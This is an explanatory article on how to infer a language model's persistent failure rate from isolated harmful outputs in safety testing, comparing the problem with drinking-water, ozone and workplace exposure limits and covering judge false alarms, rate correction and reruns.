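# Inferring a persistent failure rate from isolated failures in AI safety testing

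## What one failure can and cannot show

Safety testers run an AI system on chosen inputs and check whether any output does harm. Most trials pass, but occasionally one fails. For example, a chatbot answers a kind of dangerous request it has refused many times, or an agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email) does something its instructions forbid. The tester then wants to estimate from that isolated failure how often the system will fail in use. People who monitor water, air and workplaces have long faced a similar problem, because they often have to compare a single sample with a limit on a long-term average. Language models add further difficulties.

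One harmful output in 100 trials cannot by itself exclude a true failure rate of 0.1% or 5%. A model with the lower rate would produce exactly one failure in about 9% of such tests, and a model with the higher rate would do so in about 3%. Over the next 10,000 trials, the first model would produce about 10 failures on average and the second about 500, while scaling up the observed 1% rate would give 100.

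### Why the same input can pass and then fail

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the ones after it, so a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

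Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output only partly repeatable. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on what else the chip is processing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on four models and found that token probabilities shift between runs, most of all for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the problem mainly to server load, because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. On either account, two identical requests can get different answers for reasons the tester does not see or control.

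Some testers can no longer set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's newer Claude models reject any request with a non-default temperature.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from the judge rather than the tested model. These figures measure instability, and they overstate outright failure because they include changes from refusal to partial answer.

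### Trials, failures and two kinds of rate

A trial is one run of the system on one input or task, scored as pass or failure. A failure is a trial whose output or action meets the test's definition of harmful. The same input can pass on one run and fail on another, so each input has its own failure rate. This per-input failure rate is the probability that the input produces a failure when run again under the same settings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "elicitation probability", and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) calls it the "latent failure probability". The average failure rate is the mean of the per-input rates over a stated population of inputs.

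Two very different systems can have the same average. Take an average of 1%. In one system every input fails once in 100 runs. In another, 99 inputs out of 100 never fail and the remaining one always does. A tester who runs each of 100 inputs once will probably see about one failure from either system, and only reruns of the failing input will tell them apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, expresses the distinction as a sum:

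total variance = variance between inputs + average variance within an input

Both imaginary systems have the same total variance, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. All of it comes from differences between runs of the same input in the system where every input fails occasionally, and from differences between inputs in the system with one bad input per hundred.

Real models fall in the middle. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 inputs from AIRBench, a set of safety tests built on published AI policies, through the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The average failure rate was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of inputs that failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. This happens because an input with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in five trials and a 78% chance in 150. A short test can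 therefore estimate the average well and still miss half of the inputs that can fail.

A failure rate depends heavily on what a report counts as a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 inputs, sampling five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It reported four inputs on which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per input, but users receive individual responses, and no one can work out from the published figures how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

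The scoring rule can change the measured failure rate just as much. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack added to the wording. The share of requests with at least one "successful" harmful answer was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three scoring procedures was used. Some of these "successes" were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. As Kaur argues, a failure rate describes the model together with the way of eliciting failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

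### A steady rate produces scattered failures

A single failure followed by many passes may still reflect a persistent failure, which is one that recurs at a stable, non-zero rate while conditions stay the same. That rate can be very low. A model that fails in 1 of every 1,000 trials, month after month, will produce long stretches of passes with single failures scattered among them. Chance determines which trials fail, even when the underlying rate is constant. If a tester sees one failure from such a model, the next 100 trials would be expected to be clean.

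The probability is easy to work out. If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the result of one trial does not affect another, all *n* trials pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 100 trials has a 9.5% chance of showing at least one failure. Even a test of 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of showing none. The table applies the same formula to the example of one failure in 100.

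| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 trials | Chance of exactly one | Expected failures in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | 37.0% | 100 |
| 5 in 100 | 99.4% | 3.1% | 500 |

When the inputs have different failure rates and each runs once, Jones and colleagues use the chances of passing to calculate the chance of at least one failure: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Both versions of the formula require independent trials, but trials in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) are often not independent. If an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because they all belong to a single attempt.

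The same arithmetic explains why developers worry about failure rates too low for ordinary tests to reveal. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of inputs, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. This is the expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of unstable answers for not calculating it. The expected number is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day at a rate of one in a million, which produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on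 any given day is only 63%, because some days bring two or more and others none.

### Three separate questions

After a failure, people tend to ask "is this a real problem?" That phrase can stand for any of three questions, and each needs different evidence:

- Is the average failure rate above zero, or above some limit?
- Does this particular input fail often?
- Has the failure rate changed over time?

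One genuine failure shows that the average failure rate is above zero for any population that includes the failing input. One failure in 100 trials usually isn't enough to determine whether that average exceeds a limit, though it is enough to break a rule that forbids even a single failure. To find out how often this input causes a failure, the tester has to rerun it many times under the same settings. Those reruns provide little information about any other input.

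A claim that the failure rate has changed needs two measurements, and a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Suppose that 100 trials last month had no failures and 100 trials this month included a failure. Even if the rate stayed at 1 in 100, there would be a 23% chance of seeing no failures in the first month and at least one in the second.

The conditions must also have stayed the same between the two measurements, which outsiders cannot always verify. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name without announcing it. Announced changes can also mislead testers. Claude models have an "effort" setting that controls how much they reason before answering. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that omit this setting ran at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but run at medium on its successor. If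 a tester sends such requests to both versions and finds different failure rates, the change in effort may explain some of the difference.

### Possible is not the same as frequent

One genuine failure shows that the system can fail under the test conditions, even if it passes every later trial. Kaur separates whether a system can fail (capability) from how often it fails (frequency), and points out that passes are nearly worthless as evidence about capability, because a model that very rarely produces a harmful output will pass almost as reliably as one that cannot produce it.

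A single failure doesn't show how often the failure happens, which is what matters for most decisions. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. When the model generated the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. So the model can fail on most of these requests, but knowing this doesn't distinguish a request on which it fails once in 10,000 attempts from one on which it fails half the time, and the two call for very different responses.

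A single pass-or-fail trial doesn't show how large a failure rate is, whereas a single chemical measurement does give a magnitude. If a laboratory finds 12 micrograms of a pollutant per litre of water and the limit is 10, the result shows that the water exceeds the limit and by how much. One sample may still be a poor guide to the yearly average, since concentrations rise and fall, but it gives a magnitude to start from. In a single pass-or-fail trial, the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%, whatever the true rate is. Some judges grade outputs on a scale, including the StrongREJECT judge, which has five steps from 0 to 1, but the grade describes how harmful an output was. Finding how often such outputs occur still requires counting trials or estimating the probability in some other way.

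### Terms for weighing the evidence

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the test result, based, for instance, on earlier versions of the model. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the result.

The likelihood ratio for a failure depends on which hypotheses are being compared. Kaur considers one failure in 520 trials. This result is 1.54 times more probable under a rate of 0.1% than under one of 0.05%, which moves even odds to about three to two. But it is almost seven times more probable under a rate of 0.5% than under one of 1%, because a 1% rate should have produced about five failures. A test result that includes a failure can therefore be evidence for the lower of two rates.

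A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true rate at least a stated share of the time, usually 95%. It requires no prior. For the four inputs out of 328 in the Claude 2 test, Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, so the top is more than nine times the bottom. The interval covers only the error from a limited number of trials. If the judge mislabels outputs, or the inputs differ from what real users send, the estimate can be wrong by more than the interval indicates.

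## Compare the result with the right kind of limit

A single high result can violate one kind of limit but not another, even when both are set at the same number. A long-term average limit applies to the mean of many measurements over a period, such as a year. A ceiling limit applies to every measurement or event, so one result above it is a violation. If a laboratory finds 22 units of a pollutant and the limit is 10, the result violates a ceiling limit but may not violate an average limit. Whether one harmful output from an AI system violates a limit also depends on which kind of limit applies.

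### One high sample under an annual average

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants in drinking water, and its rules set out what follows from one high sample. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. For arsenic, cadmium, mercury and ten other substances, the limit applies to a running annual average if the supplier samples more than once a year. A supplier that samples quarterly averages the latest four results at each sampling point. Results too low for the laboratory to detect count as zero.

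Suppose the limit is 10. Quarterly results of 22, 6, 5 and 4 average 9.25, so the supplier complies, although one sample was more than twice the limit. Under the rule, a result of 45 puts the supplier out of compliance immediately, because the average would be 45 ÷ 4 = 11.25 even if the other three samples were all zero. With four samples a year, any single result above 40 has this effect.

A smaller result can also put the supplier in violation immediately if earlier results were high. If the results for the three quarters before the 22 had been 8, 7 and 6, the running average would be 10.75, which is above the limit.

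A supplier that samples once a year or less has no other results to average, so a single result of 22 breaks the limit. The state may ask for a second sample from the same place within two weeks, and compliance then depends on the average of the two. If the second result is 6, a supplier whose first result was 22 still fails with an average of 14, but one whose first result was 12 passes with an average of 9. After a violation, the supplier must sample every quarter.

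High nitrate results require a faster response because nitrate can harm infants quickly. If a sample exceeds the limit, the supplier must take another within 24 hours of learning the result. A supplier that cannot do this must warn its customers immediately and take the second sample within two weeks. The average of the two results again decides compliance, so 14 followed by 5 passes. The nitrate limit therefore applies to an average rather than to each sample, but the average covers days instead of a year. One way of preserving samples lets laboratories wait up to 28 days before analysis. EPA (2020) warns that this could delay a public warning and urges laboratories to analyse such samples as soon as possible.

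### Counting the days above a limit

Ozone levels depend on the weather, so a city with steady emissions still has occasional days of high ozone. In 1971 EPA limited the hourly average to 0.08 parts per million and let an area exceed that limit once a year. EPA meant this allowance to cover freak weather, but EPA (1978) concluded that it did not work. Wherever one exceedance can happen, a second can too, so an area could be certain of complying only if it never exceeded the limit. Compliance also depended on a single reading, the second-highest of the year, which an instrument error or a gap in the record could change.

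The oil industry's trade association and the city of Houston had both asked for a limit that allowed more reliable assessment. EPA's *Revisions to the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Photochemical Oxidants* (1979) adopted one that required the expected number of exceedances (days with an hourly average above 0.12 ppm) to be no more than one per year. "Expected" means a long-run average, which EPA estimated from three years of records. An area with 2, 1 and 0 exceedances in successive years would have failed in the first year under the old form of limit, but would pass under the new form because its average was 1.

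The three-year period was a compromise. A longer one would have smoothed out more of the variation caused by weather, but it would also have mixed old emissions with new ones, which would have favored areas where the air was getting worse. AI developers face the same tradeoff when they pool test results from successive versions of a model.

The calculation also allows for days without a measurement, as CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 50*, a reprint of the rule, sets out:

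estimated exceedances = *v* + (*v* ÷ *n*) × (*N* − *n* − *z*)

Here *v* is the number of exceedances recorded, *n* the number of days with a valid measurement and *N* the number of days that required one. *z* is the number of missing days that the rule lets a state assume were clean because the days on either side were well below the limit. For example, a station might measure 300 days out of 365 and record one exceedance, with 30 of the missing days assumed clean. Its estimate would be 1 + (1 ÷ 300) × 35, or 1.1 after rounding. After three such years the station would fail, although it never recorded more than one exceedance a year.

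Three years of counts are still a small sample. Guttorp (2006), in *Setting environmental standards*, calculated that a site whose true average is exactly one exceedance a year would pass about 65% of the time. By the same method, a site with a true average of 1.5, which is over the limit, would pass about a third of the time. The count only estimates the true rate, so comparing it directly with the limit leaves no margin for chance.

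EPA has since replaced the one-hour ozone limit with limits on eight-hour averages, but it still uses expected exceedances in its limit on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. According to the eCFR's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards*, the expected number of days per year with a 24-hour average above 150 micrograms per cubic metre must be no more than one.

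### Why single samples mislead

Many workplace limits apply to a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift. Averaging smooths out peaks within a shift, but the law does not allow the average for any shift to exceed the limit. Real exposures have no such fixed maximum. The British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) and its Dutch counterpart explain in *Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022) that most results at a workplace fall in a fairly narrow range, but a few are four or five times the median, or higher, without any failure of control.

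Hewett, in *Industrial Hygiene Exposure Assessment*, gives the records of a chemical plant worker who wore a lead sampler for 36 shifts over six weeks. The mean exposure was 18.7 micrograms per cubic metre against a limit of 50, and one shift measured 56.4. Hewett fits a curve to the data and estimates that about 2% of this worker's shifts exceed the limit, which is acceptable under his criterion of no more than 5%. The same record would fail under the BOHS procedure, which fails a workplace on any single result above the limit. Hewett recommends investigating every overexposure, but if earlier data strongly suggest that it was a chance event in a well-controlled workplace, he thinks it reasonable to record the investigation and do nothing more.

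The curve is a lognormal distribution, so the logarithms of the results follow a bell curve. Most results are low and a few are very high. *AltrexChimie, a Web Application* explains that this shape arises when many independent factors multiply together, as ventilation, workload and distance from the source might. Two numbers describe the curve. The first is the geometric mean, and half of all results lie below it. The second is the geometric standard deviation, which measures the spread. About two-thirds of results lie between the geometric mean divided by this number and the geometric mean multiplied by it. Hewett treats a geometric standard deviation of up to 1.5 as low variability and one above 2.5 as high.

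Now take an annual limit of 10 and concentrations with a geometric mean of 5 and a geometric standard deviation of 2.5. The true mean is higher than the geometric mean, because the few high results pull it up:

mean = 5 × exp((ln 2.5)² ÷ 2) ≈ 7.6

The site complies. To find how often a single sample exceeds 10, measure the distance from 5 to 10 in standard deviations on the logarithmic scale:

(ln 10 − ln 5) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76

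About 22% of a bell curve lies above that point, so 22% of samples exceed the limit. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of four exceeds it is 1 − 0.775⁴, or 64%. A regulator who applied a ceiling of 10 to quarterly samples would fail this site in almost two years out of three. If the regulator applied the ceiling to the average of the four results instead, the site would still fail in roughly one year out of five.

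A low sample is no more conclusive than a high one. At a second site with the same spread but a true mean of 12, which breaks the annual limit, 60% of samples would fall below 10. A result above 10 has a 40% chance at that site and a 22% chance at the compliant one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which is weak evidence that the limit is broken.

### What three to five samples can settle

Workplace rules nevertheless let employers stop after very few samples, provided the results are low enough. The European standard for this is EN 689, whose full title in iTeh Standards' *EN 689:2018* (2018) describes it as a strategy for testing compliance with exposure limits. *Assessment of exposure determinants and exposure levels* summarizes its thresholds for workers with similar exposures:

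| Number of samples | The group complies if every result is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10% of the limit |
| 4 | 15% of the limit |
| 5 | 20% of the limit |

If the results are higher than this but still under the limit, the employer needs at least six samples and a statistical test of whether, with 70% confidence, no more than 5% of exposures exceed the limit. The BOHS procedure also starts with three samples below 10% of the limit, but its second stage requires at least nine samples in total.

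Three samples can be enough because the measured levels carry information about exposures that nobody measured. If exactly 5% of a workplace's shifts exceed the limit and the geometric standard deviation is again 2.5, the chance that three random samples all fall below a tenth of the limit is only 0.7%. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, it is about 3%, so the conclusion depends on the spread as well as on the lognormal shape.

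### Harm that builds up and harm from one event

An average limit fits harm that grows in proportion to total dose, because low readings then offset high ones. Someone who drinks the same amount of water every day takes in as much of a contaminant over four quarters at 22, 6, 5 and 4 as over a whole year at 9.25.

Cadmium's toxic levels in air come from studies of cumulative exposure over 40 years of work. *Cadmium Monitoring at the Workplace* therefore argues that average exposure is the relevant measure, and that EN 689, which tests the highest 5% of exposures, is about ten times stricter. The argument for an average is sound, but the factor of ten overstates the excess strictness because it is based on the geometric mean. Total dose depends on the ordinary mean, which was about 50% higher in the worked example (7.6 against 5).

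A ceiling is the right limit when a single event can cause harm. Ozone causes some damage that builds up over time and some that follows short exposures. EPA found in 1978 that rubber, dyes and paint deteriorate according to their total dose, so their rate of aging depends on the annual average. A given dose harms plants more in a short burst than when spread over a longer time. People who exercise can feel effects on their lungs within an hour or two, so the health limit applied to hourly averages.

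Regulators can set both kinds of limit for one substance. Hewett cites British rules for vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, that limited exposure to 7 ppm in any shift and to an average of 3 ppm over a year. Under these rules, a worker could be exposed to 6 ppm on some days, but not on most.

When a limit permits occasional exceedances, their size matters too, so the limit protects people only if its threshold is well below the level that causes harm. The EPA considered 0.15 ppm the lowest ozone level shown to affect health, and calculated the chance that the one permitted hour a year would reach it. The chance was under 1% with the limit at 0.10 ppm and 40% with the limit at 0.14 ppm.

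### Carrying the comparison over to AI tests

A limit on the average failure rate, such as "no more than 1% of trials", is a long-term average limit, because the rate is the mean of the results when each failure counts as 1 and each pass as 0. A rule that a model must never give working instructions for a nerve agent is a ceiling limit. Of the environmental examples, the ozone rule is the closest to a failure rate, because it reduced each day to a yes or no before averaging. But the comparison fails in three places.

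A pass-or-fail result has no magnitude, so a failed trial adds only 1 to the count, whereas a single water sample of 45 can put a year's average over the limit. In a fixed test of 1,000 trials with a limit of 1%, the test's failure rate is certain to exceed the limit only after the eleventh failure. The lack of magnitude weakens clean results even more. Three workplace samples below a tenth of the limit are strong evidence that fewer than 5% of shifts exceed it, but three passes are almost no evidence that an AI system fails in fewer than 5% of trials. A system that fails in exactly 5% of trials would pass three in a row 86% of the time.

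Safe outputs cannot offset a catastrophic one. If a model gives one person usable instructions for a weapon, a million refusals to other people do not reduce the harm. The average works for arsenic because quarters with low levels reduce the total dose. A rate limit makes sense when each failure does a small and similar amount of harm, as with a slightly wrong unit conversion, because the total harm grows with the number of failures. Many systems will need both kinds of limit, as vinyl chloride did, with the ceiling reserved for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable.

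Testers can also leave a margin below the harmful level, as EPA did when it set the ozone limit. If only complete weapon instructions count as a failure, the first failure in use is the harm that the limit should prevent. A test that also counts partial answers, or dangerous actions that another safeguard blocked, can reveal a problem before that harm occurs.

The third difference is that an attacker can choose the worst input. Averages over weather work because nobody chooses how often bad days occur. US air rules define an "exceptional event", which covers human activity that is unlikely to recur at the same place, as well as natural events. A successful attack on a model is a human activity that is very likely to recur, because the attacker can save the wording and share it. In the earlier system where one input in 100 always fails and the rest never do, ordinary users who send all the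 inputs equally often see a failure rate of 1%, while an attacker who has found the bad input can cause a failure every time.

A low failure rate on an input gives little protection against someone who can keep trying it. If the input fails 1% of the time and the runs are independent, 69 attempts give an attacker a better than even chance of success. For deliberate misuse, a limit has to cover the worst input an attacker could find and account for the number of attempts allowed, because the average failure rate over ordinary use can be low even when an attacker succeeds nearly every time.

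### "1 in 100,000 uses" and "never"

If the limit is "never", one genuine failure breaks it. A limit of 1 failure in 100,000 uses allows some failures, so how to interpret one failure depends on the number of trials. The table shows what to expect from a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 trials.

| Trials | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
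| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

One failure in 100 trials is therefore strong evidence that the system exceeds the rate limit, since a system at the limit would fail in only about one such test out of 1,000. One failure in 100,000 trials is the average the limit allows. One failure in a million would suggest that the true rate is well below the limit.

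This comparison assumes that the trials resemble the uses the limit covers. Safety tests often consist entirely of harmful requests, which may be rare in practice. If harmful requests make up 1 in 1,000 uses and the model fails on 1% of them, they contribute a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 uses. The same model would fail about 1 in 100 trials of the test.

Guttorp discusses the statisticians Barnett and O'Hagan's distinction between ideal standards, which limit the true quantity, and realizable standards, which state what measurements count as a violation. Both AI limits, "never" and "1 in 100,000", are ideal standards, so neither specifies a test. "No failures in 1,000 trials" is a realizable standard that anyone can check, but passing it would not show that a system meets either limit. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass 99% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 uses,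 100 times as often as the rate limit allows, would still pass more than a third of the time.

A fixed rate also permits more failures as use grows. The ozone limit avoided this because every year has about 365 days, so one exceedance a year is equivalent to one in 365 days. The number of times an AI system is used can change from year to year. If a developer wanted no more than one expected failure a year at a million uses a day, the failure rate would have to be at most 1 in 365 million, and each doubling of use would halve that maximum.

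## Check the failure and rerun the same input

When a test reports a failure, the tester should first read the output to confirm that the failure is real. Most safety tests use another language model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. If real failures are rare, even a judge with a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Once the tester has confirmed the failure, rerunning the same input gives an estimate of how often the model fails on it.

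### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose that the true failure rate is 0.1%, and that the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, or 8%, are real failures. For a failure rate *p*, a judge that catches a share *s* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe outputs gives

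share of flags that are real = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, the share of the same judge's flags that are real rises from 48% to 91%. A judge that did well on a test set full of failures may therefore produce mostly false alarms on a safer model.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether three small models change their answers when a server processes requests in batches instead of one at a time. A program flagged cases in which a model seemed to switch between refusing and complying. A reviewer read 63 of these cases and found that only 17 (27%) were real switches. The others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a change. The review lowered the estimated rate of switching from 0.51% to about 0.16%.

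Testers can measure a judge's false alarms by running it on answers to harmless requests, where every flag is an error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Their attack-success judge flagged 61% to 70% of the answers because it was in effect flagging anything that was not a refusal. They reported no attack success rates and relied on a separate refusal judge.

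### Correcting the flagged rate

In a large test, people may not have time to read every output, but the tester can still correct the total. The share of outputs that the judge flags, *q*, combines the failures it caught with the safe outputs it flagged by mistake:

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and came from work on diagnostic and screening tests:

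*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form of the formula for language model failure rates. In the example, the judge flags 1.089% of outputs, about 11 times the true failure rate. The formula recovers the true rate of (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001.

The correction matters most when few outputs are flagged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that catches 87.1% of cases and wrongly flags 3.2% of the rest. The correction leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

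The correction is also least reliable at low rates, because it requires a very precise value for *f*. In the example, if the tester believes the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of safe outputs when it really flags 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate. If the tester believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is below zero. People have to label safe outputs to find *f*. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of them will flag 10 out of 1,000 on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

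Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected estimate. They write their formula for accuracy, but it has the same form for failures:

variance ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of test outputs, *m*₀ the number of safe outputs that people have labelled and *m*₁ the number of labelled failures. With *n* = 10,000, *m*₀ = 1,000 and *m*₁ = 100, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.37 percentage points, almost four times the failure rate in the example. About 90% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in *f*.

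Reading every output the judge flagged would take less work. In this test, the tester would read about 109 outputs, compared with the 1,100 that people labelled for the correction, and would remove every false alarm. The tester would still miss the one failure in ten that the judge did not flag.

A weak judge makes the problem worse, since the variance grows as *s* and *f* get closer together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier statistical work showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates used for a film dataset was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

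The value of *f* also depends on which outputs the judge scores. In Broadwater and Broadwater's AIRBench study, one of the two researchers checked the judge by scoring 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge caught 76% of the failures, and 81% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 safe answers, or 16%. But it flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's answers in the full test, so *f* can't have been 16% there, and using that value in the correction would give Qwen a negative failure rate. The 200 answers probably included a much larger share of borderline cases, since almost half were failures.

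To compare a model with a limit, a tester can convert the limit instead of the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by calculating the share of outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit, which is *f* + (*s* − *f*) × limit. For the judge in the example, a limit of 1% becomes 1.89% of outputs flagged, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1.0009%. The judge would flag 1% of outputs from a model that never fails, so no practical test could distinguish that model from one at the lower limit using the judge's totals alone.

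Missed failures cause the opposite error. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for customer transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could still be high, and the tester needs human labels to put any upper bound on it.

### What to inspect by hand

Before rerunning a flagged input, the tester should check four things.

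- The output. Some flagged outputs are refusals in unusual wording, or incoherent text that repeats words from the request. Scoring the same text again can also expose an inconsistent judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave Larsen five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests the judge did not give all five answers the same label.
- The scoring rule. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), 12 versions of the judge's instructions put the share of harmful answers from one model, DeepSeek V3, anywhere from 13.3% to 37.5%. The definition of failure matters too. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Gemma 3n E4B failed in 5.4% of trials if only harmful answers counted, and in 19.5% if answers without an explicit refusal also counted.
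- The settings. These include the temperature, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), the maximum length and anything the software adds by default. Broadwater and Broadwater found that the software they used had been adding a "no think" instruction to Qwen's system prompt. A higher temperature can move the failure rate in either direction, so the tester can't assume that a change of setting made the test stricter.
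- The model version. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes behind the same model name. Broadwater and Broadwater did not keep a record of the provider's exact model version, numerical precision or hardware, so nobody can repeat their runs under conditions known to be the same.

### Temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

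A failure may not repeat even with the temperature set to zero, because rounding errors can still shift the token probabilities slightly. These errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the arithmetic need not be random. The same batch of requests can give exactly the same result every time, but a request may land in a different batch on each run, which can slightly change the token probabilities. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this small change can alter which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the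 random draws.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by repeating runs in which the software always picked the most probable token. Depending on the model and condition, only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical byte for byte. Most changes in wording did not change the verdict on whether the model had refused, which differed for 1.0% to 4.3% of the inputs. The changed verdicts also nearly cancelled out, so the refusal rate on harmful requests moved by at most two percentage points in nine repeated conditions. The average can therefore stay almost the same between runs even when the result for a particular input changes.

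Across Larsen's five runs at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

Kadadekar tested the explanation by rerunning 55 inputs whose scores had changed with the batch. The scores of 22 changed again with the standard software, but none changed with a version whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. A failure that disappears when the tester runs the input alone may therefore come back when a busy server processes that input with others. Kadadekar recommends testing with the same batch settings as the deployed system.

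### Two systems with the same average

Reruns can distinguish the two systems described earlier, which both fail in 1% of trials on average. In the uniform system, every input fails 1% of the time, while in the concentrated system, 1% of inputs always fail and the others never do. Suppose that after one failure, the tester reruns the same input 20 times.

In the uniform system, the chance that none of the 20 reruns fails is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the chance that two or more fail is under 2%. In the concentrated system, all 20 fail. Even one rerun helps distinguish the two systems, because a failure is 100 times more likely in the concentrated system and a pass rules that system out.

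These figures assume a perfect judge. A judge that misses 10% of failures would flag all 20 reruns in the concentrated system only 12% of the time, so a few apparent passes do not prove that the input sometimes passes. False alarms also build up over repeated runs. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs at random has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 reruns of a safe input. One of the scoring procedures in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and after 100 runs every request had at least one success.

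A judge may also repeat its errors. If it mistakes a phrase for harmful content and the model uses that phrase every time, the judge will wrongly flag all 20 reruns. The tester should therefore read some of the flagged reruns as well as the original failure.

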